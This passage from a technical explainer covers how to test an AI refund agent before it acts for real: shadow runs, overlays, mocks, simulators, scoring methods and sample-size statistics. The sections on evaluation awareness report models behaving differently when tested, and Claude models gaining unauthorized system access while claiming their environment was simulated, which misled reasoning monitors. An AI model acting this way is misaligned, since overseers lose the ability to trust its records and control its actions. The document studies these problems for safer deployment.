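Once the interceptor has blocked a refund, it can record the request and end the run. This takes almost no work and requires no invented data. The record shows whether the candidate would have refunded the kettle, and for how much. GitHub recommends previewing writes this way when the main risk is a bad decision. But because the run ends there, the tester never sees what the candidate would have told the customer.

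The interceptor must return a result for the run to continue. Some services can supply one through a server-side dry run, in which the real service checks a request without carrying it out. The dry run in Kubernetes, which manages programs across a group of servers, checks permissions, validates the request, fills in missing settings and returns the result without saving it. No program starts or stops, and the candidate's next lookup still shows the old state.

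A Kubernetes dry run requires the same permission as the real change, so only one option in the request separates the test from a real write. The interceptor should add that option, because a candidate that omitted it even once could take down a live service.

Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual servers, offers a narrower check called DryRun. It tests whether the caller has permission and always returns an error, with a code that shows whether the request would have been allowed. If the interceptor passes this error on unchanged, the candidate may treat the restart as failed and try another way to do it, so the interceptor has to translate the code into a normal success or refusal. DryRun still can't show whether the server would have come back up after the restart.

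### Rolling back a transaction

In a database that the shop controls, a tester can let the write happen and then undo it. The candidate records its refund inside a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database saves or discards together. The candidate then reads the updated order and finishes its work, and the test software rolls the transaction back. The database applies its real rules while the transaction is open, so a refund larger than the order will fail if the database has a rule against it.

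Rollback restores the records but does not undo every effect of the write. PostgreSQL does not reuse the serial numbers it assigned to the new records, so the shop's refund numbers may have gaps. If the write caused another program to send an email straight away, rolling back the database won't unsend it.

Agents are also slow, which makes rollback awkward on a live database. After a change, the database normally locks the record against other changes until the transaction ends. If the candidate takes 30 seconds to compose its email, an employee trying to refund the same order has to wait that long. So rollback works better on a copy of the database, where the locks and missing numbers don't matter.

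### A simulated refund that disappears

The simplest way to simulate a write is to report success and do nothing else. This goes wrong when the candidate checks its work.

Suppose the customer's whole order cost $120, including the $45 kettle. The candidate looks up how much the shop can still refund, makes the refund, and looks up the amount again:

| Candidate's step | Without an overlay | With an overlay |
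|---|---|---|
| Look up the refundable amount | $120 | $120 |
| Refund $45 | Success | Success |
| Look up the amount again | $120 | $75 |
| Decide what to do next | Refund $45 again | Email the customer |

Without an overlay, the second lookup shows no change. The candidate reasonably concludes that the refund failed and tries again. The interceptor reports success again, and the next lookup still shows $120. After three attempts, the log contains $135 in refunds for a $120 order.

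In production, the second lookup would have shown $75 and the candidate would have stopped, but a tester might conclude from this test that the candidate is dangerous. The test also favored carelessness, because a candidate that never checked the balance would have passed.

An overlay fixes this by storing the candidate's simulated changes and applying them to whatever it reads later. For the refundable amount, the calculation is

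$$B_{\text{shown}} = B_{\text{arrival}} - \sum_{i} r_i$$

where $B_{\text{arrival}}$ is the amount when the case arrived and each $r_i$ is a simulated refund. It is important not to use the live balance here. If an employee has also refunded $45, the live balance is $75, and subtracting the simulated refund would leave only $30. The candidate would then see two refunds when it had made one.

Every tool that shows the refund has to use the overlay. If the order record shows the refund and the payment record doesn't, the candidate may stop to investigate a contradiction that the test created. Correcting the balance on one order is simple, but searches and totals are harder. If the candidate asks for all orders without a refund, the live database will still include the kettle order, and the interceptor has to remove it from the results.

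The overlay should also imitate the lag before a real refund appears in the provider's records. If a simulated refund always appears instantly, the test will be easier than production.

At the end of the run, the overlay contains every change the candidate would have made, and a shop can compare these with what the employee actually changed. This avoids relying on the candidate's own account of what it did. ClawsBench scores agents in a similar way, by comparing the database before and after the task.

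A tester can give the candidate its own copy of the whole system instead of correcting each read. Copying used to be slow for software that keeps a lot of data in memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses copy-on-write, in which the copies share data until one of them changes something, so only the changed parts take up extra space. With one chip-design program, this reduced the time to clone a running session from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds.

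In such a copy of the order system, searches and totals would include the simulated refund without any special rules. But the shop can't copy its payment provider's systems, so it still needs another way to simulate the provider.

### Mock services

A mock service is a program that imitates a dependency and keeps its own data. A mock payment provider would accept the $45 refund, reduce the refundable amount to $75 and reject any later refund above that. The candidate can make any number of changes without affecting a customer.

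Making a mock behave like the real service is difficult. Li and colleagues built mock versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive for ClawsBench. They recorded requests and replies from real accounts, then checked that the mocks returned the same fields and types of data and made the same changes. The mocks now have 328 such tests. Through this work, Li and colleagues found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services. A mock written only from the official documentation would probably have missed many of these.

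Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, automated much of this work. They set up test accounts on real services and sent both valid requests and deliberately faulty ones, such as those with missing fields, out-of-range numbers or contradictory values. A language model then used the recorded replies to write a program that imitates each tool, including its error messages. These programs run fixed code, so they don't need a model to generate each reply. At a refund desk, the valid requests would include real refunds, so the shop would need its own test orders.

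A mock also gets out of date. If the payment provider starts requiring a reason for every refund, the old mock will still accept refunds without one, so a candidate that omits the reason will pass its test and fail in production. The shop should rerun the comparison with the real service regularly, especially after the provider announces a change.

### Language models as simulated tools

A language model can imitate a tool without anyone writing a mock. The tester gives the model the tool's description, the candidate's request and what has happened so far, and the model writes a plausible reply. This is the quickest way to cover hundreds of tools, but the replies may be wrong.

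*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a simulator to let an agent rehearse a task before using the real tools. Fixed rules first check the form of each call, and a model checks whether its values make sense. If the call passes, a model writes a reply and updates a short summary of the current state. For example, if a cart contains three apples and the agent removes one, the summary is updated to show two. Every new attempt starts from the same saved state.

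The checks caught every error in form, but only 63% to 71% of errors in meaning, depending on the model. In one example, a tool requires a stock symbol such as AAPL and the agent sends "Apple Inc." A similar error could occur with a refund tool that takes amounts in cents. A candidate that sends 45 to mean $45 would refund 45 cents, but a simulator might treat the 45 as dollars and report success, which would hide the mistake.

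Zhang and colleagues also measured how simulated replies affect a model that judges whether an agent succeeded. They had GPT-4o attempt a set of tasks, and an official scoring program determined which attempts had worked. The judge then assessed the same attempts using either real or simulated tool results:

| Tool results given to the judge | Successful attempts it recognized | Failed attempts it caught |
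|---|---|---|
| Real | 96.7% | 87.5% |
| Simulated | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Simulation made the judge reject about five more good attempts in every hundred. The judge missed one failed attempt in eight with or without simulation, so those misses were due to the judge, not the simulator. The simulated results were fairly reliable, but a shop would need a better judge before using this setup to approve payments.

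A simulator's replies also have to reflect the candidate's earlier writes. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier system stored its replies and returned the same one whenever an agent repeated a lookup, even if there had been a write in between. At the refund desk, this would produce the same false $120 balance as a test without an overlay.

Lee and colleagues at Apple built a simulator that uses earlier calls to write each reply. In their example, an agent removes two expensive items from a food-delivery cart, and the next lookup shows the cart without them. To keep the prompts short, they give the simulator only earlier calls to the same application. That could be a problem at a refund desk, where a refund made through the payment provider should also appear in the shop's order system. Lee and colleagues use the simulator to produce training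 data, and they discard runs that a judge considers wrong. A tester who discarded runs as freely would also remove some of the candidate's real mistakes.

The simulated tools in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* check the agent's inputs and can return errors that the tester has set up in advance. This lets the tester check how the agent handles rare errors, but only ones the tester has thought of. More realistic simulation takes more material. OpenAI found that its tool simulator needed the original run and a copy of the code to produce convincing results.

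### Real writes to a disposable target

None of these simulations can prove that the real write works. Testing that requires the candidate to make a real change somewhere harmless, as in the "shadow evaluation" GitHub recommends. The tester can then inspect the result.

A shop could place a small order with its own card, then have the candidate agent refund it through the live payment provider and send the confirmation to the shop's own inbox. This exposes the agent to the provider's real delays and error messages, which a simulation can only imitate. An agent that restarts servers could similarly be tested on a spare server with no users.

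These targets are simpler than real cases. The shop's test order won't have a payment history left over from a database migration, and nobody depends on the spare server. The candidate also has to hold a credential that can make real changes. If it uses the wrong order number, it could refund a real customer, so the credential or the interceptor should restrict it to the test orders. GitHub advises keeping the target small and temporary so that it doesn't become a second system to maintain.

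| Response to a write | What it reproduces | Cost | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and stop | The decision to write | Very low | Nothing, if the block works |
| Server-side dry run | Permission checks, sometimes validation | Low, where available | A real write, if the dry-run option is missing |
| Rollback | Database rules and later reads | Moderate | Locks, used numbers, outside messages |
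| Overlay | Later reads of the records it covers | Moderate to high | Only the side effects of live reads |
| Mock service | Behavior that someone has built and checked | High to build and maintain | Nothing, if it is isolated |
| Language-model simulator | Plausible replies | Low to set up, then a charge per call | Customer data sent to the model's provider |
| Disposable target | The real write | High per case | A write to the wrong target |

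A shop can handle each tool differently. In the kettle case, an overlay is worth the effort for the refund because the candidate may check the balance afterward. The confirmation email needs only a record and a success message, since the candidate is unlikely to read it again. The shop can also run a few cases a week on its own test orders to check that real refunds still work.

### Nubank's simulated tests and live results

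Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, has compared simulated tests with results from real customers. In its 2026 study, *Screen Before You Serve*, the bank simulated every tool that stored or changed data. Read-only sources, such as the bank's help articles, could stay live.

The researchers first checked the simulator on four versions of an agent that helped customers with card deliveries. For each version, they compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones. A language model applied five pass-or-fail checks to each conversation, such as whether the agent had verified the customer's information. The table gives the average share of checks that failed.

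| Version | Real conversations | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. It also greatly exaggerated how bad version 2 was. The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.74, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The study calls this a high correlation, but four versions are too few to establish much. If the scores were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation at least this far from zero would appear about 26% of the time.

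The simulator's design made a large difference. A simpler simulator, with one language model simulating the customer and another simulating the tools, had a correlation of −0.09 and ranked the best version last. Both simulators received the same descriptions of the agent and its tools, but the more successful one also planned the conversations in advance and kept tool results consistent between calls.

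Nubank then used simulation to develop Card Management, a successor that handles a wider range of requests. The researchers compared five versions by how often each unnecessarily transferred a customer to a person. The first version did so in 22.4% of simulated conversations and the fifth in 16.0%.

In a live A/B test, the share of cases resolved without a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with Card Management than with the old Card Delivery agent, and the customer recommendation score was 36.69 points higher. The simulation, however, had compared two versions of Card Management. The first version might have beaten the old agent too, so the live result doesn't show how much of the 6.4-point improvement in simulation carried over to real customers.

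The results of another live test matched the simulation more closely. Nubank tried 29 configurations of Card Management in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose a Qwen3.5 model to replace GPT-5.2. In simulation, the Qwen model completed more conversations but failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. Nubank improved the prompt to reduce these failures before the live test. With real customers, the share of cases resolved without a person was 8.82 percentage points higher with the new model, and the recommendation score showed no clear change.

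This is good evidence that simulation can help a team find a better agent and fix faults before customers see them. The simulation also caught a setup that lacked the software for reading the model's tool calls. There is weaker evidence that simulation can reliably reject bad candidates, because both live tests involved changes that had already passed the simulated screening, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed live.

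The researchers say the simulation did not test latency, backend behavior, lasting changes to data or side effects. They learned only in production that the new model cut the response time for the slowest 5% of cases by 25%. The simulation could show that an agent would request a replacement card at the right moment, but not that the bank's systems would issue exactly one.

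## What a clean shadow record proves

Suppose the candidate has worked through two weeks of refund requests in a shadow test, with no harmful action in the log. Whether the shop should let it pay real refunds depends on how the tester scored each run, how many cases gave the candidate a chance to do harm, and what might change once the payments are real.

### Scoring a run

The simplest method is to check whether the candidate made exactly the same tool calls as the incumbent. This is easy to run and repeatable, but it can penalize a correct result or miss an error. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) gives the example of filling a tank. One call for 20 units and two calls for 10 units leave the same amount in the tank, yet strict matching penalizes the second approach. An agent that adds 20 units and then another 10 has made the expected call but left too much in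 the tank.

Comparing the resulting states avoids both mistakes. τ-bench uses this method, called final-state evaluation, in which a run passes if it leaves the database in the expected state, whatever steps the agent took.

State comparison has gaps of its own. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that it overlooks efficiency and the quality of the conversation. Suppose an employee refunded $45 once:

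| Candidate's run | Contains the employee's call? | Same final balance? | A careful reviewer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $45 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Refunds $20, then $25 | No | Yes | Acceptable, though clumsy |
| Refunds $45 twice | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Refunds $45 but tells the customer $54 | Yes | Yes | Wrong |

Inaction is a particular problem because it can be scored as success. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a customer wants to return two orders and the agent transfers the customer to a person without using the return tool. The run passed because the scoring program expected an unchanged database. At the refund desk, a candidate that did nothing would match the final state of every case in which the employee refused a refund.

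A person or a language model can instead judge whether two different calls amount to the same thing. This is the most flexible method, but model judges are inconsistent. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one model-judged test 23 times with the same agent and settings, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The score varied both because the agent took different routes and because the judge wrote new criteria for each run.

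Across four widely used tests, experts disagreed with the automatic verdict on 92 of 496 runs, or 18.5%. The error rate was 9.8% for a test that relies mainly on comparing databases and 30.5% for one with a model judge. The tests had different tasks and did not all use the same model, so these rates aren't a fair comparison of the methods. But at either rate, a log in which every run passed could still contain harmful refunds.

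Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend checking the state with fixed rules first. A model then judges only what the rules can't, such as whether the agent explained itself properly, and it can't overturn a failed check. This method agreed with the experts on 401 of 420 runs, and in the other 19 it failed runs that the experts passed. When the shop is approving payments, wrongly failing a run is better than wrongly passing one, because a reviewer can look again at a failed run but may never open one that passed.

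### The noise floor

Suppose the incumbent is an earlier version of the agent, and the candidate disagrees with it on 18% of cases. Some of that disagreement is just variation between runs of the same version. To measure this variation, the shop gives a second copy of the incumbent the same requests. If the two copies disagree on 11% of cases, 7 percentage points remain to be explained.

The subtraction doesn't identify which disagreements are real, so the tester has to rerun the cases where the versions disagreed. If the candidate pays in all five runs and the incumbent in none, the versions probably differ, but if both pay about half the time, the original disagreement was probably chance.

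Seven points is also only a first estimate, because the candidate has noise of its own. Suppose the decision is simply whether to pay, and in a given case the incumbent pays with probability $p$ and the candidate with probability $q$. If runs are independent, then

$$D_{\text{between}} - \frac{D_{\text{incumbent}} + D_{\text{candidate}}}{2} = \text{average of } (p-q)^2$$

where $D_{\text{between}}$ is the disagreement between the versions and the other two terms are each version's disagreement with itself. If the candidate disagrees with itself on only 5% of cases, the average noise floor is 8%, which leaves 10 points to explain. Subtracting only the incumbent's noise makes a more consistent candidate look closer to the incumbent than it is.

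Noise varies a great deal between models, as the controls in *The Replay Gap* showed. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had agents answer questions from GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tool use, 64 times each. On the hardest questions, differences between runs of the same question accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4o's results and about 37% of the variation in GPT-5's.

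With a limited number of runs, it is usually better to add cases than repetitions. If a tester runs $n$ cases $T$ times each, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between cases and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same case. With 400 runs, the last term is the same however the tester divides them, but the first shrinks as the number of cases grows. If $\sigma_b^2$ is five times $\sigma_w^2$, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 cases with four runs each have a 68% lower standard error than 10 cases with 40 runs each. Measuring the variance between runs takes at least two runs per case, so 200 cases run twice would be a sensible start.

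When the incumbent is an employee, the shop can ask a colleague to decide the same cases independently. The noise floor then includes differences between the two employees, which is appropriate if customers may reach either one.

### Agreement is not correctness

Where the candidate and the incumbent still disagree, the candidate may be right. GitHub's merge experiment found errors in the old code, and employees make mistakes too. But an incumbent can also have good reasons based on information the candidate wasn't given, such as the upcoming campaigns and regulatory freezes behind some operators' decisions in *RecSys Factory* (2026). Somebody has to examine the cases and decide who was right.

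The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' study needed an average of 10.8 minutes per run. At that rate, if the candidate disagrees on 18% of 10,000 cases a day, reviewing all 1,800 would take 324 hours, so the shop has to take a sample. The sample must include cases where the two agreed, because otherwise nobody would find the mistakes they share.

Suppose reviewers examine 200 disagreements and 200 agreements. They find the candidate wrong in 60 of the disagreements and both agents wrong in 4 of the agreements. Since disagreements make up 18% of all cases, the candidate's estimated error rate is

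$$0.18 \times \frac{60}{200} + 0.82 \times \frac{4}{200} = 7.0\%$$

A tester who looked only at disagreements would have reported 5.4%. If the incumbent was wrong in 120 of the 200 disagreements, its error rate is 12.4% and the candidate is the better of the two, which the disagreement rate alone could not have shown.

Reviewers should see the two decisions in random order, without knowing which is the candidate's. They should also judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. If a bank later reports that the customer's card was stolen, that doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake, because the report wasn't available when it decided.

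The sample should also be limited to the cases the agent would be allowed to handle without review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a way to choose which of an AI system's answers an organization can release without human review. It limits the error rate among the released answers, which can be higher than the overall error rate. Suppose the candidate would pay without review in 60% of cases and pay wrongly in 3% of all cases. Then 5% of its unreviewed payments would be wrong. The method also tests all the possible release rules together, because if a shop tries 20 rules and keeps the one with the best record, some of that record is luck.

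### Twenty-six days without an alarm

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) tests an unusually clean shadow record. Wu runs a system of language-model agents that writes daily digests and analyses. The system had sometimes turned its own errors into convincing text, as when it received error pages instead of source material and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis".

The candidate was an output checker that reads the finished texts once a day. Five fixed rules look for signs of past failures, such as error codes in the middle of a report. If a rule matches, a language model examines the text and must quote its evidence word for word. In shadow mode, the checker reported its verdicts without affecting quality scores or alerting anyone.

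On the first run in production, a rule against repeated filler text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources used legitimately. In live use, the rule would have raised the same false alarm every day. Wu fixed it on the day of that first run, before the official test period began, and the checker then ran for 26 days without issuing a verdict.

Wu set the conditions for going live before reading the shadow data, so that enthusiasm for the new tool couldn't influence them. The checker had to have no unfixed, recurring false alarms and either one confirmed catch or a clean test period. Running it on quiet days also had to cost almost nothing. It met all three conditions and went live in late July. A checker that could never raise an alarm would have met them too, and Wu acknowledges that the record didn't prove Wu's checker was useful.

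The 12 recorded days of live use that followed also produced no verdicts. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was therefore zero out of zero. Following rules fixed in advance, Wu reported it as undefined rather than saying the checker had raised no false alarms.

The offline tests help explain what the absence of alarms meant. The checker caught all six examples of known failures and raised no alarm on four good texts, but it missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left no text to check.

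The checker could clearly have caught only 3 of the 24 incidents. They came from a period of roughly three months, which suggests about one such incident every 30 days. At that rate, even a perfect checker would have had a 42% chance of reporting nothing for 26 days ($e^{-26/30}$), compared with 100% for a useless one. The lack of reports is therefore very weak evidence that the checker works. Wu had also improved the system since those incidents, so there may have been even fewer faults to find.

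Later events showed that faults could occur without the checker raising an alarm. It raised none on another 56 recorded days up to early October, but in August Wu noticed that a nightly report had invented a credibility label and rated a social-media source too highly. None of the five rules could have detected either problem, so Wu added a sixth.

A refund agent logs more decisions than this, often thousands, but most of them may carry little risk. If only 12 of 3,000 refund requests are false claims, the candidate has 12 chances to pay one by mistake. The shop can add old claims that later proved false and run the candidate on them by offline replay. A clean result on 500 of those would be much stronger evidence of how the candidate handles fraud than a clean result on 3,000 ordinary requests.

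### From a clean record to permission

To get from "no harmful action in shadow" to "safe to enable", the shop has to accept five premises:

1. The shadow cases are representative of the cases the agent will handle.
2. The agent behaves the same when its actions count.
3. Any harm would have been visible in the log.
4. The world will not react differently to real actions.
5. The sample is large enough.

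A clean record alone doesn't establish any of them.

### Whether the cases are representative

Shadow traffic consists of past requests, even if only last week's. Suppose the candidate makes harmful mistakes in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 2% of gift returns. In November, when 5% of requests are gift returns, its overall rate is about 0.2%. In January, when the share rises to 30%, the rate more than triples to 0.67%, although the candidate hasn't changed.

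The shop can correct for changes it expects by scoring gift returns separately and giving them January's weight. It can't do this for a situation nobody has thought of. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude models, which gained unauthorized access to real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In its later assessment, Anthropic says its pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic calls building tests that represent real use an open research problem.

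Shadow traffic is the best available answer to this objection because customers supply odd combinations that a test author wouldn't invent. The shop can also narrow its conclusion. A clean record on ordinary returns may justify letting the agent refund them, while gift returns still go to an employee.

### Whether the agent behaves the same when its actions count

Language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If a candidate recognizes the shadow test and behaves differently because of it, the record doesn't show how it would behave at the refund desk.

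In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

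These figures don't show how often an agent notices a test while it works. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and regard the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. The results also depend on which model wrote the real-use transcripts, which accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Models from all three companies rated conversations with one version of Claude the most realistic.

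It is less clear that recognizing a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. Stating that the situation was a test had a limited effect on the benchmark answers of open-weight reasoning models. However, such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one safety test, and in other experiments, reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions. But a model may instead comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences, according to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*.

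The measured effects of test awareness on behavior have often been small so far. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it studied the behavior of only one model in depth. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behavior.

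A tester can't rule out the problem by searching the log for such remarks. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used a coding model trained to write type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) more often in tests. They regenerated its reasoning until it no longer mentioned testing, but a 7.0% difference in type hints remained. In a smaller model, the difference was 65.3%. Both models were trained to behave this way, so the experiment shows only that a model can treat tests differently without saying so.

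The most serious objection is that an agent can make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as a simulation. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its environment was simulated despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic made the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged more possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. A refund agent that has learned to explain away signs that its environment is real could be reckless with real money, even if its shadow record is clean.

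The best reply is to measure the difference. Shadow traffic has an advantage because the requests are real, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 flagged real and regenerated conversations about equally often. Simulated tool results may be less convincing, so the shop needs to check its own setup. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) also suggests measuring awareness separately for each configuration, after the character configured to be wary of exploitation was the most vocal about being tested.

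If the incumbent is an agent, the noise-floor test can also serve as a control. The shop compares the incumbent's live decisions with those of a shadow copy, then compares two shadow copies with each other. If the live agent and its copy disagree on 11% of cases but the two shadow copies disagree on 6%, the shadow setup may be changing the agent's behavior. Real delays and errors could also cause the gap, but in either case the shadow record is a poor guide to live behavior. If there is no gap, the shop still can't be sure about the candidate, which may be newer and better at recognizing tests.

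Some evidence can come only from real use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low. It added that its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

### Whether the log would show the harm

A log contains only what somebody decided to record. If the interceptor logs refunds but not the candidate's messages, the log won't show that the candidate promised to pay $500. If the scoring program compares only balances, it will pass a run in which the candidate told one customer about another's order.

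The part of the system that reads the log can also be faulty. In September, Wu found that the output checker had always read only the last section from any source that published more than once a day, and had silently skipped the rest.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic tested such monitors on its incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A tester should therefore score what the candidate tried to do before reading its explanation.

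The shop can measure how much it misses by planting known faults in copies of the logs, as Mohammadi did, and giving them to the same reviewers and scoring programs. If they catch a share $d$ of the planted faults, then an upper limit on the rate of detected failures becomes an upper limit on all failures when divided by $d$:

$$p_{\text{all}} \le \frac{p_{\text{detected}}}{d}$$

A limit of 0.1% rises to 0.11% if the review catches 45 of 50 planted faults, and to 0.2% if it catches only half. The correction depends on how well the planted faults represent real ones, and it can't account for a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant.

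### Whether the world would react differently

Once the refunds are real, people may learn that the candidate doesn't always ask for evidence. Suppose it pays 20% of false claims. If 50 of 10,000 daily requests are false, it pays 10 of them. If false claims then rise to 200 a day, it pays 40, even though it still pays the same 20%.

Dishonest customers can also try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines a related problem in tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. It points out that a record with no successes is evidence about individual attempts, while the risk after release depends on a long series of them. If each attempt to deceive the refund agent has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 4.9%.

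A shadow test of single conversations would not show whether progress carries over from one attempt to the next, but this greatly affects how many attempts a false claim needs. Suppose the claim must pass three checks, with a 10% chance of passing each. If every failure sends the customer back to the first check, success takes an average of 1,110 attempts at individual checks. If the shop's records keep each approval, it takes an average of 30.

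This premise is the hardest to defend with shadow data, but the shop can reduce how much depends on it. It can report mistakes per false claim as well as per request, so that it is prepared for a rise in false claims. It can also limit repeated claims and start every new conversation without earlier approvals. Other action paths provoke less of a reaction. For example, an agent that clears temporary files from a server has no customers who might learn to exploit it.

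### Whether the sample is large enough

Suppose the candidate takes $n$ independent actions, each with the same probability $p$ of a harmful failure. The probability of a completely clean record is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

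By the rule of three, 3,000 clean actions put the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher than that, 3,000 clean actions in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. At 10,000 actions a day, a 0.1% failure rate still means about ten failures a day.

The upper limit on the failure rate is much higher for any small group within the sample. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives a limit of 13.9% after 20 clean trials. If the shadow test included 150 gift returns and the candidate handled them all correctly, its failure rate on gift returns could still be as high as 2%. If the test included 12 false claims and the candidate refused them all, it might still pay up to 22% of such claims.

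A single failure raises the number of actions required. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 clean runs are enough to establish a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, but that a tester needs 77 runs if one fails and 105 if two fail. To establish a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 actions with no failures, 4,700 with one and 6,300 with two. If the shop fixes the fault, the count should start again because the agent is a new version.

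All these figures assume that the actions are independent. An agent often takes several actions in one session, and if it misunderstands the customer at the start, they may all be wrong. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of actions per session and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten actions per session and a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 actions are worth only about 810:

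$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3000}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} \approx 810$$

The upper limit rises to about 0.37%, or 37 failures a day. To bring it back to 0.1%, the shop would need 11,100 clean actions in 1,110 sessions.

The shop can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because there are no failures to compare. It has to use something else, such as the candidate's minor mistakes or an earlier version's failures. The formula is also only an approximation when there are no failures. A more cautious tester can count each session as one trial. With 300 clean sessions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of sessions that contain a failure.

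Repeating a single task is the extreme form of clustering. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated runs of one task as independent trials, and notes that a reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials. If the candidate refunds the same kettle correctly 3,000 times, the shop has plenty of evidence about that refund but little about others.

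For refunds, a large enough sample is feasible. At 10.8 minutes per session, reviewing 1,110 sessions would take about 200 hours, or a week's work for five people. Losses are also easy to limit. If the shop caps each refund at $50, ten wrong payments a day cost it at most $500.

The same approach doesn't work for rare actions with serious consequences. An agent that restarts servers ten times a day would need 300 days of shadow testing to reach 3,000 restarts. By the rule of three, a clean record over that period would still be consistent with about one harmful restart every 100 days.

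## Canary traffic with real users

In a canary test, real customers read the candidate's answers, so the shop can measure things a shadow test can't, such as whether customers accept the candidate's explanations or write again a week later with the same complaint.

Live comparisons are slow, so teams often want to skip them. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, concludes that releasing a change on offline scores alone is safe only under strong assumptions, which are hard to verify and can stop being true. Live results also vary partly by chance, which no offline score can predict, so a naive estimate can understate how informative the score is. In Schultzberg's example, the naive estimate is that the offline score explains 24% of the variation in live results, when the true figure is 60%. A team with only a handful of live comparisons, like Nubank with its four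 versions, can't tell whether it could skip the next one.

### How much damage a canary can do

Google defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The time limit and the evaluation distinguish it from a slow release. The part with the change is the canary, and the rest is the control.

Suppose a new version fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is

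$$0.05 \times 0.20 = 1\%$$

A full release would have failed one request in five. A 1% error rate is also easy to overlook in the totals for the whole service, so Google recommends measuring the canary and the control separately.

Canaries work well for ordinary software. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, as Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* (2019).

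However, this calculation counts every failure equally. That is reasonable for web pages, since a user can usually reload a page that fails. Google notes that its calculation covers only availability, not incidents such as a data leak. For an agent, those other incidents matter most. If a failed page load costs the shop five cents on average, one mistaken $500 refund costs as much as 10,000 of them.

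A better measure of exposure for an agent is the number of actions it can take, multiplied by the worst loss from each:

$$E = \sum_i n_i L_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the largest number of actions of type $i$ that the candidate can take before somebody stops it, and $L_i$ is the worst loss from one such action. In the table, we assume that the shop allows one refund per customer and that its largest order is worth $2,000.

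| Canary | Refunds a day | Largest refund | Most the shop can lose in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of traffic, capped refunds | 500 | $50 | $25,000 |
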